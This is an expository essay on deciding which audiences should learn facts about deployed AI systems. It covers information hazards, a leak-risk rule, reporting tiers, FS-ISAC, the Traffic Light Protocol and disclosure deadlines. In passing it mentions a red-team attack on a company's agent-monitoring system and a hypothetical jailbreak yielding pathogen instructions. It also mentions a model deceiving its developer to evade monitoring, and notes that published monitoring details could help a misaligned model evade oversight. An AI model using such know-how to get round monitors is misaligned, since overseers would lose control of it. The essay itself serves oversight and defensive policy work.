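# Who should be told what about deployed AI: the public, auditors, regulators and competing labs

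## What is a deployment fact, and who might be told it?

AI companies keep learning about their systems after release. They can see how many people use a chatbot and for what purposes, which customers they banned, and which protections failed, while outsiders see much less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of AI developers (often called "labs") hold most of the data on how people use AI.

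A deployment fact is a piece of information about an AI system in real use, including use inside the company that built it. Examples include the number of people who open a chatbot each week and the exact wording a fraudster used to get it to write phishing emails. A company could publish the weekly figure at little risk, but publishing the wording would help other fraudsters as well as people trying to block them. Tiered disclosure addresses this difference by giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same matter, under different confidentiality rules.

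The definition excludes facts about training, such as where the data came from, how much computing power the developer used and how engineers designed the model. It also excludes the results of tests before release, such as benchmark scores and the findings of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) similarly separated information about a system from information about its use, and classed incident reports as information about use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they publish, has separate headings for usage data and for monitoring after deployment.

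Testing a model before release cannot replace gathering facts about its deployment. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that risk depends on how people and institutions end up using a system, which nobody can fully predict beforehand. In recruitment, one of their examples, a tester can discover before release that a model marks down applicants with certain names. But it would take usage data to learn that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, so that one applicant may face the same bias wherever they apply. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety rules will let some serious harms through, so governments need a system for collecting reports of harm after release.

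The company that trained a model does not always hold the facts about its use. Stein and colleagues describe a supply chain with several links. Duolingo, for instance, is a downstream developer, a company that builds its own application on someone else's model. It built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4 and receives its learners' data directly. OpenAI, which hosts the model, also processes the data, but customers expect it to respect their privacy. Where a developer lets anyone download a model, people can run it on their own machines, and there may be no company that can measure its use.

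### The kinds of deployment fact

Stein and colleagues sort the information into three categories. One category, integration and usage data, covers which firms build a model into products and which industries and regions rely on it. A typical item is the volume of requests a model handles for each industry. A government could use that figure to notice that a critical sector had come to depend on one supplier, and a competitor could use it to find gaps in the market.

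Application-level use is what people do with a product in context. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. These aggregate figures are harmless, but the chat logs behind them, which belong to the same category, are far more sensitive because people put private matters into their prompts.

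The remaining category is impacts and incidents, which covers effects on people and society as well as particular events in which something went wrong. For example, a screening tool might reject job applicants because of their names. Company records are often a poor guide to this category, and Stein and colleagues expect outside observation to do better. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in cloud services, and harm spread thinly over many people is probably even harder for a provider to detect. Sidhu and colleagues note that discovery sometimes depends entirely on reports from those affected.

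Four more specific kinds of fact need names of their own, because most of the hard choices about disclosure concern them.

A misuse case is an instance of someone using a system for a prohibited purpose, such as running a covert influence campaign. Companies can also report misuse in bulk, as counts of declined requests and closed accounts. Stein and colleagues see two drawbacks even in the counts. They may inform attackers, and a company that must publish them has a reason to search less thoroughly for misuse, since lower numbers look better.

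Safeguard performance means how well a company's protections work, such as the filters that block dangerous requests or the monitors that watch AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein, of the non-profit evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The existence of these vulnerabilities and the way to exploit them are separate deployment facts.

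A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether it also counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near harms, as Sidhu and colleagues report, while a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires actual harm. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to an authority. Most of these involve death, injury or other harm, but one type requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Aviation and other mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

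AI use inside the company is easy to overlook because customers don't see it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Charnock and colleagues would ask developers for more consequential facts, such as what proportion of changes to the training process for new models a human expert reviews. Outsiders can try a public product and complain about it, but they learn about internal use only what the developer chooses to disclose, unless someone gives them access.

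### The four audiences, and some others

The public can use deployment facts to choose between products, judge whether a company keeps its promises, and press for new laws. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call public disclosure the gold standard for accountability. They say its main difficulty is that it also informs competitors who would copy a method and applicants who would game a screening system. Some material, such as partly redacted code, would also be of little use to people without training.

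There is some evidence that current transparency serves ordinary users worst. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people and found that 28% of end-users thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers. Only 56 of the respondents were policymakers, and the team found many of them through personal contacts, so the survey is stronger evidence that audiences differ than of how much they differ. It also covered transparency in general, including labels and source citations, so it does not establish which deployment facts users would want.

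An accredited auditor is an assessor whose competence and independence a recognised body has confirmed. Auditors can examine records that a company would not publish, test its claims, and then publish a conclusion without the underlying detail. They often work through structured access, which lets approved outsiders use a model or dataset under controlled conditions without the company handing it over. Cofone and Strandburg advise examining how auditors get their funding, because an auditor who depends on the company's goodwill may represent the public poorly.

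Regulators have legal authority that the other audiences lack. They can compel answers, compare companies and order changes. Stein and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors the effects of medicines already on sale and can respond with a new warning label or, in the extreme case, by removing a product. Data is of little use to a regulator without the staff to analyse it, so Stein and colleagues recommend that governments build that capacity as they start asking for data.

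Peer labs are other companies that develop frontier models, and they are usually competitors. They may be the audience best able to act on a technical warning, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, and a lab that hears of it in time can fix its own system. They also have the most to gain commercially from a rival's usage data. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab learned that a rival had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, it might feel compelled to speed up its own.

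Other groups may also need to be told in particular cases. Downstream developers need to know about faults in the model their product uses. People harmed by a system may need to learn that AI was involved before they can seek a remedy. A court can let their lawyers or experts see confidential material under a protective order, which bars them from passing it on. Vetted researchers can ask questions that a company would not think of or want to ask. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic collected the data, and the researchers analysed the aggregate results. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

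### Sharing, reporting and responding

Facts are also shared through different channels, which people in the field often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to distinguish these channels in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
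|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

Suppose a customer gets round a model's safeguards and obtains instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The company's security team closes the account and repairs the safeguard, perhaps with help from outside specialists. This is incident response. If the event meets a legal definition, the company must notify the authority by a deadline, which is incident reporting. If the company describes the technique to other labs so that they can test their own models, it is sharing information. Each of these activities involves different information about the event. A deadline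 that suits the authority may fall well before anyone at the company understands the cause.

The Forum argues that companies should share near misses and other early warnings mainly on a voluntary basis. It reasons that companies will say less to one another if a candid remark can trigger a legal duty to report, and that very broad duties would overwhelm authorities with trivial reports. Both effects are plausible, but the Forum's members are also the companies that wider duties would bind, and voluntary sharing lets them decide what outsiders hear. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who would require companies to report near misses, and others who argue that events too small to notice individually can add up to a severe harm that only an authority with all the reports would see.

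### Why neither full publication nor full secrecy works

Publishing everything would help attackers as well as the public. The risk that true information will reach people who can do harm with it is usually called an information hazard. A working method for defeating a safeguard is a clear example. Publication can also expose users' private lives and, as with the misuse counts, discourage a company from examining itself closely.

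Full secrecy avoids these problems but leaves everyone dependent on the company's word. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for a situation in which someone who is supposed to act for another person has interests of his own. A company may keep a fact confidential for a sound reason or to hide a bad decision, and outsiders who cannot see the fact cannot tell which. Their article covers systems that make decisions about people, such as loan and hiring software, and focuses mainly on gaming and trade secrets rather than pathogens. Their argument about motive applies to AI companies in general, but their view that few secrets are justified applies less easily, because revealing a dangerous method may do far more harm than revealing how a lender scores applicants.

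A company can ease much of the conflict through differential disclosure, which means splitting an event into parts and sending each part only to the audience that needs it. In the pathogen example, the public could learn that a safeguard failed and that the company repaired it, while peer labs receive the technique and an auditor examines the repair. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies the same idea to demographic data about users, which companies could reserve for auditors and agencies. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a summary of internal use and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. They leave the sorting of disclosures into tiers for later work, and expect labs to decide for themselves until the risks are clearer.

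## How do you decide which audience should see a fact?

Suppose an AI company discovers that a fraud ring has been using its chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a bank. The ring got past the company's filter with one prompt. The company knows the prompt's wording, how many accounts used it, the names of some victims (they appear in the chat logs), how long the filter failed, and how much traffic the product handles overall. There is no reason to expect that the same people should see all of these facts.

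### Harm from true information

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The fraud ring's prompt is a data hazard. An idea hazard can exist without any detail, because someone with the right training may be able to work out how to make something, such as a fission bomb, after hearing only that it is possible. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already public. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm to find a good one, and a defender who announces what worries him most shortens that search.

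These distinctions matter because the usual compromise, publishing a summary and withholding the details, deals with the data hazard but may leave the other two. If the company announced only that a fake customer-service script defeats its filter, an experienced fraudster could probably reconstruct the prompt.

Bostrom catalogued hazards without trying to estimate how common or serious they are. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because information brings large benefits and ignorance is also dangerous. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a secret can draw attention to its value, and that secrecy policies have often served special interests. A company that calls a fact an information hazard has given a reason for caution, but it still has to show that the hazard is large.

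### Costs to the company and its users

The main risk in disclosing some facts is to the company's business. Bostrom uses the term "competitiveness hazard" for the risk that a rival grows stronger by learning something. The traffic figure in the fraud case is an example. Such facts often become less useful to rivals over time, so delaying publication is an easy way to reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a developer could first tell auditors and regulators how its internal models relate to its public ones, then publish the information after a short delay.

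Embarrassment is a different harm, although a company may describe both as commercial sensitivity. If the filter failed for six weeks because nobody read the alerts, disclosure is useful partly because the damage to the company's reputation gives it a reason to read them next time. But fear of embarrassment also makes people less frank. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. An engineer who expects the public to read an incident review may likewise write a less candid one. This seems a good reason to send the full review to a confidential reader, but not much of a reason to hide the incident itself.

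The privacy risk of disclosure falls on users, who usually have no say in it. The risk exists even if the data never leaks. Bostrom describes a government database that works exactly as its builders intended and later passes to a government with worse aims. A regulator that collected raw chat logs would create the same risk.

### Can the recipient check the fact and use it?

A disclosure is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that under their own proposal for reports on internal AI use, a developer could understate its risks, and outsiders without access to the models would have trouble noticing. Some figures can be checked by technical means without opening the underlying data. A simpler method is to let an outsider read the full report and comment on the public version. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that its model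 Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR's published review discussed the redactions as well as the argument. The need for verification can therefore justify telling an auditor about a problem the auditor has no power to fix. This also helps the public, because a redacted report is more credible once someone independent has read the full version.

The recipient also has to be able to act on the fact. Another lab's security team could test the fraud ring's prompt on its own filter within hours, and the bank could warn its customers. An ordinary chatbot user can do nothing with the prompt, but could use a plain warning that fake bank messages have become more convincing.

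Regulators are a harder case, because sending detailed technical material to an agency with too few expert staff risks leaks for little immediate benefit. But an agency that never receives the material cannot learn to use it, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats building that expertise as urgent.

Sometimes the company does not know who could act on a fact. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous AI capabilities from companies and others, and pass noteworthy reports to the defenders best placed to respond. The proposal concerns what models can do rather than what people have done with them, but a clearinghouse could route the fraud ring's prompt the same way.

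### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Facts about attacks are useful to both attackers and defenders, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines which side gains more. It starts from a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear that people would mass-produce fake news with it. Critics replied with arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders need to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that arguments about software flaws carry over to AI research.

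Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not otherwise have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another. It therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

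Whether disclosure helps defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to distribute. All three factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. According to the researcher, no simple remedy was completely effective except giving up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks building by building.

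Shevlane and Dafoe thought many forms of AI misuse were more like flaws in locks, which are hard to fix, than flaws in software. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. No patch can remove that habit, and nobody would want to remove it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, damage security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

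Their subject was research, meaning papers, code and trained models. Applied to deployment facts, the same questions give more varied answers.

Blocking a prompt that defeats a hosted chatbot's filter does not show that the prompt is safe to publish. The company controls the only copy of the system and can change the filter centrally, as it could fix a flaw in a website, so it loses little by describing the prompt after the fix. But the fix may block only one wording, and the method may still work when rephrased, on a rival's model, or on a downloadable model that no one can recall.

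Like the cloned voice, the bank messages exploit customers' trust. A public warning does some good, but publishing the exact text of the most effective messages would mostly help other fraudsters.

Misuse cases also differ from research in who already has the knowledge. By the time a company finds the prompt, at least one group of attackers has it and may have traded it. Publishing it would help less capable fraudsters who have not heard of it, and there may be many of them. The defenders are easy to name because only a few companies run frontier models, and telling them privately provides most of the defensive benefit of publication. Shevlane and Dafoe allowed for this kind of restricted circulation. The case for it seems stronger with deployment facts than with research, where nobody can list in advance everyone who might contribute to a defence.

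Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a company monitors its own AI agents could help a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, evade that monitoring. The 2020 framework did not cover this possibility. A model could easily learn the details if it can search the web or if its training data includes the published description.

The framework offers almost no guidance on usage figures. Knowing how many people use a chatbot for tax advice gives an attacker little help, and publishing the number benefits research and public debate, which are benefits Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out. Their analysis supports being careful with attack techniques and safeguards, but it cannot justify withholding statistics.

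### A rule, and the arithmetic of leaks

All these considerations fit into one simple rule. A company should share a fact with an audience when

B > p × H + C + V

Here B is the expected benefit of that audience knowing the fact, p is the probability that the fact leaks to people who would misuse it, H is the harm they would then do, C is the commercial cost and V is the loss of privacy for users. B is higher if the audience can check the fact and act on it. H is small if attackers already know the fact. If the fact is published, p is 1.

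The probability p grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose the company sends the fraud ring's prompt to 40 organisations, each of which independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. With five recipients it would be about 5%.

Suppose, using invented values for the other terms and leaving aside commercial losses and harm to privacy, that a leak does 100 units of harm. The prompt works on models run by five of the 40 organisations. Telling those five is worth 30 units, and telling the other 35 adds 8. If the company tells only the five, the expected harm is about 5 units, for a net gain of 25. If it tells all 40, the benefit rises to 38 units but the expected harm rises to 33, for a net gain of only 5. Telling all 40 still passes the rule, but it is a much worse choice than telling only the five. The company should therefore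 apply the rule to each added group separately, counting only what that group adds.

The 33% estimate assumes that leaks are independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. If all 40 organisations read the prompt on one shared portal, and it can leak only through a break-in there, the chance of a leak stays near 1% however many of them log in. However, a single break-in would also expose everything else on the portal. The estimate may be too low if recipients take less care because there are 39 other suspects. They may also pass the fact on, so that 40 recipients become 200, which is why cybersecurity teams use labels such as the Traffic Light Protocol to specify how widely a warning may be shared. Recipients also differ in how careful they are. If one of the 40 has a 20% chance of leaking and the rest have 1%, the total rises to about 46%, and dropping that one organisation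 reduces the risk about as much as dropping 22 of the others.

Wide sharing is also much safer for facts that soon stop being dangerous. If the 1% is an annual figure and the prompt stays dangerous for five years, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. If the labs fix their filters within a month, it is about 3%.

Nobody can measure B or H precisely, so the rule will rarely settle an argument, but it does help people find out what they disagree about. A company that applies the rule on its own behalf will bear all of C, including the embarrassment, while most of B goes to other people. It will therefore tend to share too little even if it estimates B, H and C honestly, which is a reason to agree in advance on which kinds of fact go to whom.

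### The allocation by Kolt and colleagues

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit allocation of this kind. It sorts what a developer knows into three categories and names the recipients of each. Three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind or did the work there, and the rest came from universities and policy institutes.

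| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, planned training runs, fields in which people use the model, usage trends and statistics | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, customer screening, occasions when procedures failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

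The reasoning behind the table is mostly commercial. Only governments receive details of development and deployment, because those details would help competitors. Information about dangers and remedies goes to more audiences because it helps every developer make its own models safer.

Government bodies need four things to qualify: enough information security to protect what they receive, the technical competence to understand it, the staff and legal authority to respond, and the independence to respond impartially. Kolt and colleagues describe this combination as a new capability that governments will have to develop. They expect different agencies to suit different facts, so a biosecurity agency, for example, would receive the biological ones. Independent experts must also be able to keep secrets. They need expertise in a relevant field, preferably one where government is short of it, and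 a habit of looking for weaknesses.

A reciprocity rule applies to developers, who receive information only if they contribute it. The rule rewards joining and stops a company from collecting its rivals' warnings while keeping quiet about its own failures. It leaves open how much a member must contribute, and whether competitors can exchange such information without breaching antitrust law. If a small developer stays out and never hears of a dangerous technique, its users and the general public suffer for a decision they had no part in. An exception for urgent warnings would probably not weaken the scheme much.

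Kolt and colleagues rely on differential disclosure to protect trade secrets. An incident report would describe the hazardous use the developer observed but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. A developer could also tell only some government agencies about a capability with both civilian and military uses.

They would remove the developer's name from some of the reports that go to other developers and experts, to protect reputations. Agencies that pass the four tests would still see the name. They admit that readers could sometimes guess it, for instance from the kind of tests a developer ran. The guess will often be easy because there are so few frontier developers, and an incident involving a well-known product feature would identify its maker at once.

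Two further obstacles are legal exposure and bad faith. A duty to report test results might lead some developers to test less thoroughly, and some may submit incomplete or wrong reports. If the scheme is voluntary, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a bond on joining and get it back in stages as they participate in good faith. If it is part of regulation, the law could give developers safe harbour from liability arising from their reports, and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Kolt and colleagues do not choose between requiring reports on fixed dates and requiring them after triggers such as a new level of risk.

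### Where the allocation runs into trouble

The table does not list the public as a recipient. This is partly because Kolt and colleagues were designing a channel for safety-critical reports and assumed that developers would keep publishing technical documents. But if only experts receive the reports, the public has to trust that someone else is acting on them.

Usage statistics are the clearest case. By the rule above, a figure for a whole industry or country has a low H and, if the company aggregates it properly, a low V. The only reason not to publish it is the commercial cost, which evidently does not always deter companies. Anthropic already publishes what share of conversations is personal and how use rises before the US tax deadline. Kolt and colleagues would reserve usage trends and statistics for government, without distinguishing a national total from a breakdown by customer.

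Withholding usage figures also makes the reports that are shared less useful. Suppose independent experts learn of 12 incidents in which a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. That would be alarming in a hundred thousand medical conversations, but might not be in a hundred million. The experts have no right to know the number of conversations, so they cannot work out the rate.

The authors concede that their categories overlap. They give the example of a state-of-the-art alignment technique (a method for making a model behave as intended), which is both a capability and a safeguard, but they do not say whether other developers should see it. Deployment facts often fall into more than one category too. For example, "The filter failed most often for business customers in Brazil" is a fact about both a safeguard and usage.

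A deeper problem with sorting facts by subject is that facts on the same subject can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In an appendix on cybersecurity, Kolt and colleagues list the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and "disclosed vulnerabilities/exploits" among the facts that go to other developers and outside experts. So under their table a rival could receive a working attack but no statistics on how many people use the product. This makes sense if the main worry is competition, but is nearly backwards if the main worry is misuse.

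The authors list eight obstacles but leave out user privacy, which should be among them. Their appendix on biosecurity proposes that developers share with competitors and experts, as well as government, records of usage policy violations and of who has had access to hazardous biological capabilities. Some of the people in those records will be legitimate scientists.

### Later proposals

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum sort facts mainly by level of detail. Their *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether a model could help someone create a biological threat. Under these tiers, the public receives the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, which include agencies, researchers and other developers, receive full threat models and detailed methods. Specific vulnerabilities go only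 to those who have to act on them, such as the developer, the evaluator or national security bodies. They may be shared more widely once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. This approach avoids the oddity in Kolt and colleagues' treatment of exploits, and it lets a fact change audience as it becomes less dangerous.

The Forum also lets the tier depend on the result. A report should normally name the model tested, but not if the test exposed a weakness that would significantly raise the biological risk. But a reader who knows this policy can infer bad news from a missing name. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness whenever a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. The Forum's general test is stricter than the rule above, since it widens the audience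 only when there is high confidence that no hazard will follow. A comparison of costs and benefits would sometimes favour sharing a mildly hazardous fact that many defenders need.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of mitigation. A developer can publish descriptions of how it trains a model to behave well, because these seldom reveal a particular weakness. Descriptions of the filters and monitors that catch violations may reveal one, so they should go to trusted outsiders. For research claims, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) separates openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. At one step of its four-step ladder, researchers publish their materials after removing attack details and other capability-relevant parts. A company could do the same with misuse figures by publishing how it counted the banned accounts but withholding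 the prompts that got them banned.

Governments might also hold less information. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential government register that contains only what its purposes require. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both this paper and the Kolt proposal. Developers would, for example, describe what each model does and summarize how they monitor it after release, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. If it leaked, a register of summaries would do far less damage than a collection of full incident files.

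*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about estimating the risks of advanced AI. Participants supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some would match the level of detail to each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. This is easier to administer than the four tests of Kolt and colleagues, because an official can look up a clearance, but it gives weaker evidence of whether the recipient is competent or impartial. Participants also saw a need for a trusted intermediary outside both government and industry, since companies may hesitate to give data directly to a regulator.

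*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lets the company that was reviewed decide what to disclose and to whom. The company may disclose nothing, only the fact that it was reviewed, a summary or a detailed report, and may choose differently for the public, business customers, industry bodies and government. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar range of options, including one in which the developer gets a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but the evaluators keep editorial control of the published report.

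Companies have so far had a good deal of discretion over what they disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is based on a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR let companies withdraw silently and contested relatively few of their redactions. It stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public are told. Companies' own commitments leave them even more discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and that it "may" consider telling other organisations. The evaluation gave the developer 50% on this criterion because the wording was vague.

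## What can be learned from how cybersecurity shares information?

Banks and software makers had to decide who should be told sensitive facts long before AI companies did, and they settled much of the question in written rules. A bank that is attacked learns things that would help other banks defend themselves, but making those facts public could embarrass the bank or help other criminals. Some of the resulting arrangements have run for more than twenty years, so there is evidence of how they perform in practice.

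### How an ISAC works

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization through which an industry shares information about security threats. The financial industry founded FS-ISAC in 1999 in response to a 1998 US presidential directive. FS-ISAC says its members now hold $100 trillion in assets across 75 countries.

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022, restrict membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Companies that sell security products can take part on separate terms, but they cannot use the members' chat or the platform that holds the alerts. Small American banks and credit unions can choose to receive only critical warnings.

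Suppose the fraud ring from the earlier example sends one bank's customers fake messages that link to a fake login page. The bank can submit the link to FS-ISAC but is not required to. Software checks that the submission comes from a member and extracts the indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that let a defender recognise an attack, such as the fake page's address. It compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases. Analysts then assess the submission and publish an alert, leaving out the bank's name unless the bank explicitly approves.

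Other members read the alert on an encrypted site. Some also subscribe to a feed that delivers the indicators straight to their security systems, so a bank could block the fake page before anyone there reads the alert. For major incidents, FS-ISAC holds calls within hours of the announcement.

Leaving out a bank's name protects it fairly well because readers have thousands of firms to guess from. Doing the same for a frontier AI developer would protect it much less because there are so few of them.

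FS-ISAC also keeps bank regulators out of its channels, except for authorised staff who need the information to protect the regulator's own systems. Central banks and supervisors have a separate FS-ISAC forum, where they too can submit information anonymously. FS-ISAC's analysts work with government cybersecurity centres and the police, but share a member's information only with that member's permission. This is almost the reverse of the allocation by Kolt and colleagues, who would let government see every category. Banks can presumably speak more freely when their supervisor is not listening, and the arrangement is tolerable because supervisors can make banks answer questions in other ways.

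Members also may not discuss their prices, terms, sales or plans, or use the forums to organise a boycott of a supplier. A bank can therefore tell its rivals a great deal about an attack without disclosing these commercial details.

### The Traffic Light Protocol and its limits

All information in FS-ISAC carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) that tells recipients how widely they may share it. A British government centre devised the protocol in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, now maintains it. Version 2.0 became authoritative in August 2022 and has four labels, one with a stricter variant (FIRST, 2022).

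| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it from the source, such as the people in one meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

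In the fraud case, the AI company might send the prompt to five other labs under AMBER+STRICT. Their security staff could test it but not forward it to customers. The company could send a description of the fake messages to banks' security teams under GREEN, and it would label a warning to the public CLEAR.

The middle labels in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, AMBER and GREEN, allow wider circulation than they might seem to. Under AMBER, "clients" means everyone who receives cybersecurity services from the organisation, which for a large security company could be thousands of firms. If the source of a GREEN message does not define the community, recipients should assume it is everyone who works in cybersecurity or cyber defence. An AI company that used GREEN without a definition would be letting recipients share its information with a very large group of people it doesn't know.

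Organisations also apply the labels differently. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* still uses WHITE, the old name for CLEAR, and has no AMBER+STRICT. FS-ISAC's AMBER covers a member's staff and contractors but not its clients, so it is narrower than FIRST's AMBER. Someone who belongs to both communities could easily share more than the label allows.

TLP also has no technical enforcement. A label does not encrypt a file, stop anyone from copying it or record who has opened it. FIRST leaves encryption and handling rules outside the standard and does not intend the labels to override freedom of information laws. The protocol is not legally binding either, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pointed out in a notice that Vulners reposted. It works because people who break the rules can expect others to stop sharing information with them.

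A contract can make the labels somewhat more enforceable. FS-ISAC writes them into its membership agreement, treats unlabelled information as AMBER and holds members to the restrictions even after they leave. This gives it grounds to act against a member who leaks, but only if it can find out who did it.

The labels have no expiry date either. A message marked RED stays RED until the source changes the label, even if the danger passed years ago. The source may add its own restrictions, and presumably a date for lifting them, but the standard doesn't require a date. Software security has a separate practice for deciding when secrecy should end.

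### Secrets with a deadline

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker first and the public later, usually by a set date. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch, and the date keeps it from putting the work off.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known deadline. It gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker succeeds, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that people have time to install the patch. A flaw fixed on day 40 would become fully public on day 70. If the maker misses the deadline, the details come out on day 90, though a maker that is nearly finished can get 14 more days. The limit is only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then leaves defenders uninformed and doesn't stop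 the attackers.

In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier step on a trial basis. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which company and product the flaw affects, when it sent the report and when the 90 days run out. It gives no technical details. One aim was to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, because they are often slow to adopt the original maker's patch. This is differential disclosure by date, in which the public first learns that a problem exists and later learns how it works. The announcement creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard by telling attackers where to look, but the name of a large product narrows their search very little.

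There is reasonable evidence that publicly disclosing security flaws makes companies fix them faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosure. They estimated that once a flaw became public, the chance that its maker would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws. The study measured the effect of disclosure, not of a pending deadline for it, but a deadline presumably works because companies expect the pressure that follows disclosure.

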